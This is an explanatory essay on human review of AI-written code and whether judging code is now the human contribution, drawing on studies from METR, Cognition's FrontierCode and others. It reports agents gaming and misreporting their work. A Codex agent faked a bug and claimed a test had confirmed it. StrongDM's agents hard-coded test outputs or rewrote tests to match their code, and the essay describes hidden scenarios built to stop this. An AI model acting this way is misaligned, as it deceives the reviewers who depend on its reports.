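# Human review of AI-written code, and what counts as a person's own contribution

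## What code review is and how AI-written code enters it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Companies and volunteer projects have done this in some form since the 1970s, and for nearly all of that time people wrote the code being reviewed. AI systems now write a large share of new code. Many developers say their job is shifting toward judging what these systems produce, which raises the question of whether the result still counts as their own work. The answer depends largely on what happens to a change between the request for it and its acceptance. A small example shows most of that process.

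### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop has a function (a small named piece of a program) that converts the dates customers type into the form the shop's database uses. The function reads the month first, as Americans write it. A customer in London types 25/12/2026, and the site rejects the date because there is no 25th month. She complains, and someone at the shop writes up the complaint as a task.

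A programmer takes it on. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a store that holds every past version, and he works on a separate copy so that his unfinished work doesn't affect customers. His fix reads the date month first and, if that gives an impossible date, reads it day first. He tries 25/12/2026 and gets Christmas Day. He then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code that others review before it goes in.

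On many projects this sets off automated tests, programs that run the code and compare what it does with what somebody expected. An old test feeds the function 12/25/2026, and a new one, which the programmer wrote along with the fix, feeds it 25/12/2026. Both pass, but the fix is still bad. A Londoner who types 3/4/2026 means the 3rd of April, but 3/4 is a possible date in either order, so the function never tries reading the day first and stores the 4th of March. No test covers that date, because the programmer wrote the test with the same case in mind as the fix.

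*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes the review tool used at Microsoft, which showed reviewers a list of the changed files, the author's description, the changed lines highlighted, and comment threads attached to particular lines. Other review tools work in much the same way. A reviewer who opens the pull request for the date fix sees perhaps six new lines and a sentence of explanation. If they remember that the shop has British customers, who write the day first, they might ask how the fix handles 3/4/2026, and the answer would show that the fix is wrong.

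The rest is a loop, which *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) describes step by step. The reviewer either accepts the code or sends it back with suggestions, and the author then changes it and submits it again. There is always at least one round, and there is no upper limit. In the example, the programmer makes the function take the customer's country as an input, adds a test for 3/4/2026 and resubmits the code. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept or refuse changes to the project, makes the decision. On a small team, the maintainer is often also the reviewer. Accepting the change into the project's main code is called merging it. If the new version then breaks something, such as a phone app that never sends a country, someone can revert the change, which means undoing it after the merge.

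Many projects have never worked this neatly, and code with no recorded review existed long before AI. Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 mature open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. All of them claimed to review every change, but only two did. Some well-known projects mostly reviewed newcomers' code and let established developers skip review. Of the two that reviewed everything, one merged only changes that reviewers had accepted, and the other put changes into the main code first and reviewed them there.

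### What review was for before AI

In the formal code review that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, groups of people went through code line by line in long meetings to find defects. The lighter, tool-based kind that replaced it came to serve other purposes too. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft as they reviewed code, and then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was still the top reason for review, and 44% of the programmers put it first. Another 39% put first improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making the code more readable or removing parts that no longer do anything.

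Fewer than one programmer in ten ranked spreading knowledge of the code first, but all but one of the interviewees mentioned learning without being prompted. A reviewer who has read the date fix knows that the function now needs a country, so somebody still understands it if the programmer leaves.

Responsibility is harder to find by name in the survey, but some managers wanted review so that nobody could change the code "secretly". Beller and colleagues make the author responsible for carrying out the task and the reviewer responsible for ensuring that the result meets the project's standards. When a parcel arrives a month early, the shop can look up who wrote the change and who approved it. But review also spreads responsibility. One of the Microsoft managers liked it because it diluted any "rigid sense of ownership" over pieces of code.

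In practice, reviews only partly met these hopes. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject and found that 29% proposed improvements to the code and 14% concerned defects. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about small logic errors and five were about security. They favour the explanation that finding defects takes more understanding than any other part of a reviewer's job, and that reviewers don't have enough of it. One senior developer told them that the hardest part of a review is understanding the reason for the change.

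Review comments don't always lead to changes, so Beller and colleagues looked at the code instead. They took the two projects that reviewed all their code, a toolkit for monitoring software quality and a package for simulating molecules, and compared what programmers first submitted with what reviewers finally accepted. They classified more than 1,400 changes by hand. About 75% affected only how easy the code was to understand and alter later, and the rest affected what the program did. Changes to the explanatory notes that programmers leave in code were the largest category, at around 20%, and renaming made up another 10%. Changes to the program's behaviour ranged from roughly a fifth to a third across the samples. The proportions were close to what earlier researchers had found in companies and universities.

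The ratio supports the claim that, before AI, much of code review dealt with things automated tests cannot check. A test can show that a function returns Christmas Day, but not whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code. I don't think the ratio shows that review is mostly tidying. It counts changes without weighing their importance, and one repaired date function may matter more to the shop than forty better names. It also leaves out every fault that the reviewers missed.

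### The same fix with AI

AI can enter code review at several points, and how much the reviewer has left to do depends on where it enters. Here, "AI-written code" means code whose text an AI system mostly produced, whatever a person did before or after.

In the mildest case, the AI completes lines. The programmer starts typing the date fix, his editor suggests the rest of the line or the next few, and he accepts the suggestion or types over it. He sees each piece as it arrives and submits the pull request under his own name. The reviewer probably can't tell that an AI was involved, and the process is the same as before.

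Alternatively, the AI writes a draft and the person edits it. The programmer describes the problem to a chatbot, gets back a whole function, reads it and changes what he dislikes. He no longer has to work out the logic to write the code, so whether he notices the trouble with 3/4/2026 depends on how well he reads. How much he changes also affects whether the result counts as AI-written. It does by any ordinary standard if he keeps nearly all of the draft, and it doesn't if he rewrites most of it, but people will disagree about the wide range in between.

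A coding agent is an AI system that goes further: it takes a task, edits the files, runs the tests and can submit the change itself. Given the customer's complaint, it can open a pull request with a description, a fix and perhaps new tests. Those tests deserve the same suspicion as the programmer's own, because they may well rest on the same assumptions as the fix. The reviewer may also be the first person to read any of it. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft who could not follow a change went to talk to its author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. An agent can answer questions about its code, but there may be no colleague who has already thought the change through.

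People also write comments under an agent's pull request that look like review but only instruct the agent, and these do not by themselves amount to human review, however many there are. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) separates comments that steer an agent, by telling it to fix a failing check or update a file, from people's other comments. For example, telling the agent to get the date tests passing is steering, while asking how the code reads 3/4/2026 is review, because the person had to read and judge the code to ask. The line is blurry in practice, and the paper's category for all other comments includes both a bare "looks good to me" and detailed criticism.

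In the final case, nobody reads the code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, named this "vibe coding" in a post on the social network X in February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI proposed without reading it and pasting error messages back in until they went away, and he thought the method tolerable for throwaway weekend projects. The term has since broadened, and Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) use it for heavy reliance on AI in general in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study of reviewers. The original sense is more useful because it separates code that someone has read from code that nobody has. A vibe coder at the shop would type 25/12/2026 into the website, see it work and move on, leaving a customer to discover the problem with 3/4/2026.

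It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether someone reviewed AI-written code carefully or merged it unread. A programmer working alone might read every line an agent wrote, find it good and merge it without leaving a comment. The project's records would look the same as if he had never opened the file.

### How much code AI writes

The broadest current figure comes from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts a large part of the world's code. More than 40% of pull requests there in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which covers GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in a month. The figure counts how changes started, so it includes drafts that people later rewrote, and it doesn't measure the code's quality.

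Researchers without GitHub's access have to look for the marks that agents leave in public, such as a line in the record of a change naming the agent as co-author. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found such marks on 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages in October, and on 17.8% of a snapshot of 1,990 recent ones in late November. Both figures are minimums because some common ways of merging remove the marks, and much of what people write with AI inside an editor is submitted under their own names. The count also depends heavily on which marks a study looks for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to find 850,157 commits (saved steps in a project's history) by one agent, Claude Code. Looking only for bot accounts, as most adoption studies do, would have found 3.3% of them.

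The measured share of AI-written code also depends on which projects are studied. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports visible signs of AI in 4.1% of 308,354 commits to packages that much other software depends on. Contributors to such projects could be using AI less or disclosing it less, and we can't tell which by counting visible signs.

Researchers can also look for unmarked AI-written code by examining the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions from developers in the United States. But they first posted the work in June 2025, so the estimate predates most of the recent rise in AI-written code.

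The share of AI-written code inside companies is usually measured by asking developers. *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports a survey by DX, a firm that sells measurements of developers' work. Developers at more than 400 companies put the share at an average of 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% a quarter earlier. DX counts code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", which is close to the meaning used here. Near-doubling in a quarter is very fast for a survey average, but the steep climb in GitHub's counts makes it more plausible. DX treats the answers as estimates of how much work people hand to AI, and warns that some may exaggerate if they think their employer is watching.

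Google reports an even higher share. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this figure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the code was subject to engineers' approval.

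## The argument that human work moves from writing code to judging it

Google's engineers now approve far more new code than they write. Many developers expect their own jobs to go the same way, and some argue that the most valuable part of the work stays with them. Put together from several of them, the argument has four premises:

1. Producing code has become cheap.
2. The code is sometimes wrong or unsuitable in ways its tests don't show.
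3. A competent person can check the code for less than it would cost to write it.
4. Someone must answer for the result.

If all four are true, human value now lies in deciding what to build, verifying it and choosing what to keep.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) comes close to making the full argument in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*. He complains about junior engineers who submit huge untested pull requests and leave reviewers to find out whether they work. Almost anyone can now get a model to produce a thousand-line change, so he no longer sees much value in producing one and thinks the value lies in "code that is proven to work". He adds that a person has to be accountable for the code because a computer "can never be held accountable".

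Andrej Karpathy described a similar division of labour in a talk in June 2025. According to Wang's summary in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), AI generates and people verify, and the faster they repeat this loop, the better. That means making verification quick and easy, and keeping the AI "on tight leash".

Coding agents now work with less supervision. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, dates the change to December 2025, when he noticed that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent's code. He still wants people in charge of "aesthetics, judgment, taste, and oversight", and a bug in his own app, MenuGen, shows why. Customers sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. His agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and get nothing,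 but a test that used the same address for both would pass.

### Verification, judgement and curation

"Judging code" covers three tasks, and it helps to keep them apart because the premises hold better for some than for others.

Verification means checking whether the code does what somebody asked for. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find which past change had introduced a bug. After a few obviously wrong answers, it gave a plausible one and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something seemed off, so he tried both versions by hand. The agent had set up an artificial browser environment that faked the bug.

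Willison's method of verification has two steps. The developer first uses the new feature by hand and watches it work, then adds an automated test that would fail if someone removed the change. For the shop's date fix, that would mean typing 3/4/2026 into the website, seeing April, and writing a test that the old function fails. Neither step involves reading the code, so a change can meet Willison's standard of proof without any human review.

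Judgement means deciding whether the code was the right thing to ask for, since a feature can pass every test and still not belong in the project. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, Steve Francia, who writes as spf13, describes maintaining Afero, a widely used open-source library for working with files. He had 55 pull requests waiting. AI tools helped him flag problems and update dependencies, but they couldn't determine whether any of those 55 changes belonged in the project. That depended on the project's plans, old arguments about its design and constraints that nobody had written down.

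Much of the human's time may go into deciding what the code should do. Craycraft (2026), in *Who's reading the code your AI writes?*, mentions a consultant who spent about 80% of the day working out what a client needed and getting the specification exactly right. Claude then implemented it without the consultant's involvement. This example comes from a single engagement and was reported by the consultancy that sold it.

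Curation means choosing which of several workable results to keep, if any. Francia left an agent called Jules running on two smaller projects while he went on a cruise, and came home to more than 120 pull requests. They contained only about five distinct changes, which Jules had resubmitted every day because he hadn't merged the first ones. The problems Jules had found were real, but every fix needed some correction, and Francia had to check each duplicate before closing it. Thomas Ptacek's essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* describes a more optimistic, hypothetical working day, in which a developer starts 13 tasks, makes coffee and returns to 13 pull requests. The developer rejects three, sends five back with comments and merges five.

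### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

The third premise has the most support from other fields, but it is the hardest to defend for code. The mathematician John Cook (2024) gives the classic example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. If code were like that, AI's unreliability wouldn't matter much, because people could throw out the bad answers with almost no effort.

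*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* replies that this intuition comes from a special class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Code is only partly in that class. Anyone can check whether the date fix works on a particular date, but they have to think of testing that date first.

Thomas Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, an essay he had drafted about a year earlier, denies that review can do what the argument needs. AI's defenders like to compare it to an intern and say that reviewers should therefore expect mistakes and read everything. Depierre accepts the comparison, but he argues that an author this prone to error needs a thorough review. The quick review that most companies practise is, in his view, fine for spreading knowledge and enforcing surface rules.

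According to Depierre, research on thorough code reviews found that people tire after about an hour and that reviews faster than 400 lines an hour are rarely good at finding defects. He guesses that most people could manage two hour-long sessions a day. A developer could then add at best a few thousand lines a day to a project, and more realistically under 1,000, including tests and configuration. A better AI wouldn't raise this limit, because someone would still have to read the code.

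He thinks the situation is actually worse, since the research measured people reviewing other people's code. He cites tentative evidence that reviewers of AI-written code find fewer defects but are more confident that they have found them all. Enthusiasts also want to give AI the code that is hardest to review. Ptacek, for example, recommends AI for all Bash scripts, where one wrong punctuation mark can be harmless or can wipe a computer.

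Depierre's point about speed proves less than he thinks. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) uses 200 lines a day as the baseline for describing how AI has changed output. Two of Depierre's sessions would cover 800 lines in two hours. Lines are a poor measure, and Karpathy finds AI-written code bloated and full of copying, so 800 lines of it may do the work of far fewer. But Depierre's own figures still leave room for a large gain. His other claim, that reviewers of AI-written code miss faults without knowing it, would, if true, defeat the argument that human work moves from writing code to judging it.

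Diomidis Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests several reasons for the difficulty. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code has to understand it first, or the change won't work. But someone reviewing an AI's change that has already passed its tests can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. People are bad at noticing when they don't understand something. In a well-known psychology study, students overrated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers. AI-written code also tends to look right when it is wrong, and people tend to trust what automated systems recommend.

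If Spinellis is right, a proper review takes much the same understanding as writing the code. Understanding may have been most of the work all along, in which case having AI write the code would save little. Francia goes further, calling evaluating and merging changes "far harder than writing new code", but his reason is that a maintainer must judge how a change fits the project's history and plans. Maintainers needed that judgement just as much when people wrote all the changes, and AI has mostly given them more changes to consider.

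To change his mind, Depierre wants studies of how many defects people find in AI-written code, how fast they find them and how much they can review in a day. He would also accept evidence that reviewing AI-written code is so different a task that the old limits don't apply. Measurements of reviewers are directly relevant, but they need to be compared with measurements of the same people writing the code themselves, which he leaves out, because people also make mistakes when they write code. The premise holds if AI-written code, once reviewed, has no more faults than theirs and takes less of their time in total. It could easily hold for web forms but not for Bash scripts.

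### Whether anyone has to read the code

A reader could accept everything Depierre says about reviewers and conclude that they should stop reviewing. Glyph partly supports that conclusion in *What Is Code Review For?* He repeats the 400-line limit and says that catching bugs isn't the purpose of review. He advises developers to treat AI more adversarially than a human colleague. Whenever it makes an error, they should add an automated check that will fail if the error recurs, because explaining the mistake to the AI teaches it nothing lasting.

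In July 2025, StrongDM, a security software company, set up a team of three with a charter that banned writing code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's technical chief and a member of the team, says its rules also forbid people from reviewing code. He calls what the team built a software factory.

The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. If a test only checks that a function returns "true", a function that always returns "true" will pass. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. So the team wrote "scenarios", which describe a user's task from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase so that agents couldn't fit their code to them. An AI model assesses the results. The team then estimates the fraction of all runs that would probably satisfy the user, which it calls "satisfaction".

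The software had to work with other companies' services, which limit how often anyone can use them. The team therefore built working imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and several others, and ran thousands of scenarios an hour against them. Machines now do most of the verification, while people at StrongDM still use their judgement to define what a system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter.

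Willison (2026) visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demos. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, he likens the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, which is expensive but very effective. His main worry is the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which Willison works out at $20,000 a month. A bigger gap is that McCarthy doesn't say how many faults reached customers, which makes it hard to know whether the factory works.

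Luu does give figures, from before AI. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small processor maker that didn't review code by default. About 1,000 machines tested its designs around the clock, most of them generating and running new random tests, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. He has since worked at software companies that rely on review, and he estimates that they ship perhaps a thousand times as many such bugs per person. When people tell him that chips are a special case, he replies that he has tried the method on every kind of software they said it wouldn't suit, and that it worked each time.

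This is the best evidence that reliable code doesn't need a reader, but Centaur relied on people to achieve that reliability. It had roughly one test engineer for every designer, and Luu estimates that testing took 55% of all effort. He finds that AI writes poor tests when unprompted. Even when he asks for random testing, its tests miss things that a hasty person would have covered. He hasn't yet managed to build a loop of agents that keeps improving software without some outside feedback, such as occasional human input or customer complaints.

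StrongDM and Luu both dispute the second premise, or at least that it will stay true. They would agree that tests miss things, but they argue that good enough testing can shrink what it misses until reading the code adds almost nothing. Researchers could check this by having skilled programmers read a sample of software that nobody had reviewed, and counting the serious faults that checks of its behaviour had missed. They could then compare the software's failures in use with those of similar software that people did review.

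Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Ptacek takes the traditional view that developers should read the code they merge because they are responsible for it. But being responsible for code doesn't strictly require reading it. A company can accept responsibility for a product, pay for the damage and fix the faults without any employee having read the code.

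Willison found that by May 2026 he was no longer reviewing every line his agents wrote, even for software that other people would rely on. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service, where he would read the instructions, try it out and look at the code only if something broke. The comparison makes him uneasy because Claude Code, unlike the other team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time unchecked code works, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't.

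How much code a person must have read to answer for it is partly for courts, customers and projects to decide, and no experiment will settle that. But answering for code also means being able to repair it. In July, Willison (2026) passed on an argument from a talk by Geoffrey Litt that people need to understand code well enough to keep taking part in the work, and that without that understanding they have little to contribute to what happens next. Researchers could test this by planting the same fault in programs whose owners have read them and in programs whose owners haven't, letting everyone use whatever agents they like, and timing the repairs.

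## How good AI-written code is before a person has reviewed it

How much a reviewer can add depends on what is still wrong with AI-written code after it passes its tests. If almost nothing is wrong, StrongDM loses little by leaving its code unread. Several groups have checked passing code against a stricter standard, and each found a good deal wrong that the tests had missed. The amount varies a lot between models, though, and the study that asked real maintainers to judge the code used models that are now more than a year old.

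### What maintainers made of code that passed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model gets a project's code and a report of the problem, and writes a change. Automated tests then check whether the change fixes the problem. A score of 60% means that the model's changes passed the tests for 300 of the 500 problems, but the model may fix a different share of the problems that projects face in general.

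METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, checked that reading in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated tests had passed 265 of the changes and rejected the other 31, which METR included to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. Those 31 covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of them.

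Maintainers sometimes disagree with each other or with their project's past decisions, so some rejections don't reflect the quality of the code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR counts that rate as 100% and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it.

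We can calculate from those two gaps that, on average, about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Using the adjusted figure, maintainers would have rejected about four in ten of the attempts that passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

Maintainers' pickiness doesn't explain why the models scored lower with them than on the automated tests. The maintainers rated the human changes, on average, about 90% of the way to being fit to merge, so many of their rejections of those changes must have been over finishing touches. METR recounted, passing any change the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human changes passed, but the models still scored only about half as high as on the automated tests.

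The comparison with people is less fair. The human changes had already been through review when the projects merged them, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old changes. In the models' favour, METR deleted stray debugging files the agents had left behind and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project might not do. METR warns against using the results to compare AI with people. It doesn't claim the models were incapable of passing review, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

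The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes had bugs or didn't fix the problem, others fixed it but broke something else, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

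Better tests could have caught the rejected changes that didn't work, but not the ones that worked and were badly written. Rejections for badly written code remain as models get better at passing tests, which weakens the argument that enough testing can replace reading the code.

METR also found that the models' scores with maintainers rose by 9.6 points a year less than their test scores, but this result is fragile. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a difference. The code changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines. Current models are much stronger than any of the five studied, so the 24-point figure doesn't describe AI-written code in December 2026.

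### A benchmark for code that is fit to merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn a maintainer's decision into something a computer can score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task instructions are short, and the model has to work out the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

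For each task, the maintainer lists what an acceptable change must do. Some items are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero because the maintainer would refuse it. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of all the listed items that the change meets, including those, such as readability, that wouldn't prevent a merge. Each model tries every task five times, and Cognition averages the results.

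Ordinary automated tests check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. Other checks limit which files the change may touch and how many lines it may add. A second AI model judges readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria. An AI tool can adapt the tests to fit a good solution that uses different names from the maintainer's.

FrontierCode also runs the tests the agent wrote on the old, broken code. They must fail there, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix did anything. A test can meet this requirement and still be too narrow. In the online shop's date fix, the programmer's test used 25/12/2026, which the old function rejects, so it would meet the requirement without checking 3/4/2026.

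The maintainers tested their grading by writing deliberately bad solutions to see whether any would pass, and then valid but unusual ones to see whether any would fail.

The scoring can be demanding. One task asks for a single function that prints a C++ program's warnings to the error output, and for every warning to use it. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest to the error output directly. A user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scores zero.

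| Version and tasks | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 50 hardest | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0, 100 hardest | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.1, 100 hardest | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% |
| 1.1 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 | November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3% |
| 2.0 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

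The test kept changing during the five months between the first and last rows, so their scores can't be compared directly, even though the last is almost four times the first. The 13.4% covers only the 50 hardest tasks, and the same model scored 51.8% on all 150. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score 12 points higher than in June on the 100 hardest tasks, and the main change was the version of the benchmark.

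Version 2.0 then made the tasks harder. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the model solutions change 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on 2.0 than on 1.1, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Anthropic reported the 49.1% for Fable 5.2 when it released the model. Two weeks later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported 47.3% for Opus 5.5, up 1.8 points from Cognition's October figure for the same model. Fable's lead over Opus is also 1.8 points, so it may not reflect a real difference between the models.

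Cognition has an interest in these numbers. It sells a coding agent and trains its own models, including SWE-2.1, which scored 41.3% on version 2.0, up from its predecessor's 24.1%. It's also a customer of Anthropic, the company at the top of the table. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes Cognition's team running nearly every generation of Claude. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't be trained on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the blockers are reasonable. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard. Still, it's mildly reassuring that Cognition's own model came fourth or lower on the test.

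No change can score above 100%, so Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of its attempts cleared every blocker. The share is probably higher, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. The standard is also stricter than the one many projects apply to people, so the score doesn't mean that a maintainer would refuse half of Fable 5.2's changes. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and its audits often found subtle edge cases in those merged changes. One contained a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. METR could divide by 68% to allow for such problems, but FrontierCode scores include no such adjustment.

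### Code that works and isn't safe

Tests usually check that a program does what its users need, not whether an attacker can make it do something else, such as show one customer another customer's orders. A change can therefore pass every functional test and still be dangerous.

Early studies found security problems in AI-written code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people a series of security-related programming tasks. Some of them had an AI assistant that ran on one of OpenAI's Codex models. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Around the same time, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code they had GitHub Copilot write, as Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*.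 Those models are many generations old, so neither result applies to the code that current models write. There is less reason to expect the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found to have gone away, because it was in the people using the assistant.

Newer security tests score the same code on both whether it works and whether it is secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions had a security fault.

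That ratio overstates the risk in everyday use, because Zhao and colleagues chose requests where the human programmer had introduced a vulnerability. The original programmers therefore scored zero on security. SusVibes is stronger evidence that functional tests miss security holes than that AI writes less secure code than people do. Also, Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025.

Endor Labs, a security company, runs a leaderboard for more recent models, on which Claude Fable 5.1 has taken first place. Every benchmark of this kind has the problem that the projects' own fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and remembering a fix doesn't help it write a feature that nobody has built before. Some of the security tests demand details that nobody could be expected to guess. Endor Labs leaves those tests out of the score but still runs them, because an agent that passes one may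 be remembering the published fix. It also examines the order of the agent's edits, because an agent can reproduce the known fix early on and then rework it until it looks original. Endor Labs removes confirmed cheating from the scores.

### How often agents get it wrong along the way

Gao and colleagues surveyed 126 studies of bugs in AI-written code, covering studies published up to June 2026. Of these, 83% reported functional bugs, meaning the program does the wrong thing, and 59% reported stability problems, such as crashes, slowness or code that is hard to maintain. Just under half reported syntax errors, which stop a program from running.

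These are percentages of studies, so they don't measure how often AI-written code is wrong. The studies also lag far behind the technology. GPT models appear in 85% of them and Claude models in fewer than 10%, and half rely on existing public datasets such as HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises whose tests contain errors. Syntax errors matter less than they did, because a coding agent that runs its code will notice and fix them immediately. The survey is more useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, though it leaves out studies that are mainly about security.

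*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) gives an error rate for a recent agent, though for only one project. Over several weeks, Claude built a 21,000-line Python tool that works out the format of the messages Apple's programs exchange. A person gave 678 instructions and wrote none of the code or tests. Most studies of AI-written code look at finished changes, which don't show the mistakes the agent has already corrected. Leith kept the session transcripts, so he could search for places where a test failed, Claude edited something and the test then passed.

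Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to see whether a test would detect it, so not every such place was a mistake. Leith had an AI model sort the cases and then checked every supposed defect himself. Claude wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3%) it introduced an error that the tests caught before it saved the change. Eight of the errors were in the tests and four were in the tool. In the other three, Claude had changed the code correctly but not updated a test.

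So an agent's own tests do catch some of its errors, despite many warnings that the tests and the code share the same assumptions. It's encouraging that only four errors were in the tool. But the count includes only what the tests caught, so it would miss any error that Claude built into both the code and its test. There is also no human figure to compare it with, because hardly anyone records the mistakes that programmers fix before anyone else sees them.

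Leith also checked what Claude told its user. Simple statements of fact were right 94.3% of the time, and diagnoses of a problem's cause 89.3%. Since a reply usually contains several such statements, between a fifth and a quarter of replies had at least one error. In one case, the user couldn't find a file that Claude had mentioned, and Claude said the file was in its own workspace. Twelve lines later, Claude ran the same command there and got the same error, because the file had never existed.

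A person reviewing an agent's pull request may have only the agent's explanation of it to go on. If Leith's rates held elsewhere, that explanation would often be false.

### Agents that aim at the test

Agents sometimes pass tests by writing code just for the tests instead of doing the task, as StrongDM's agents did. Researchers call this reward hacking.

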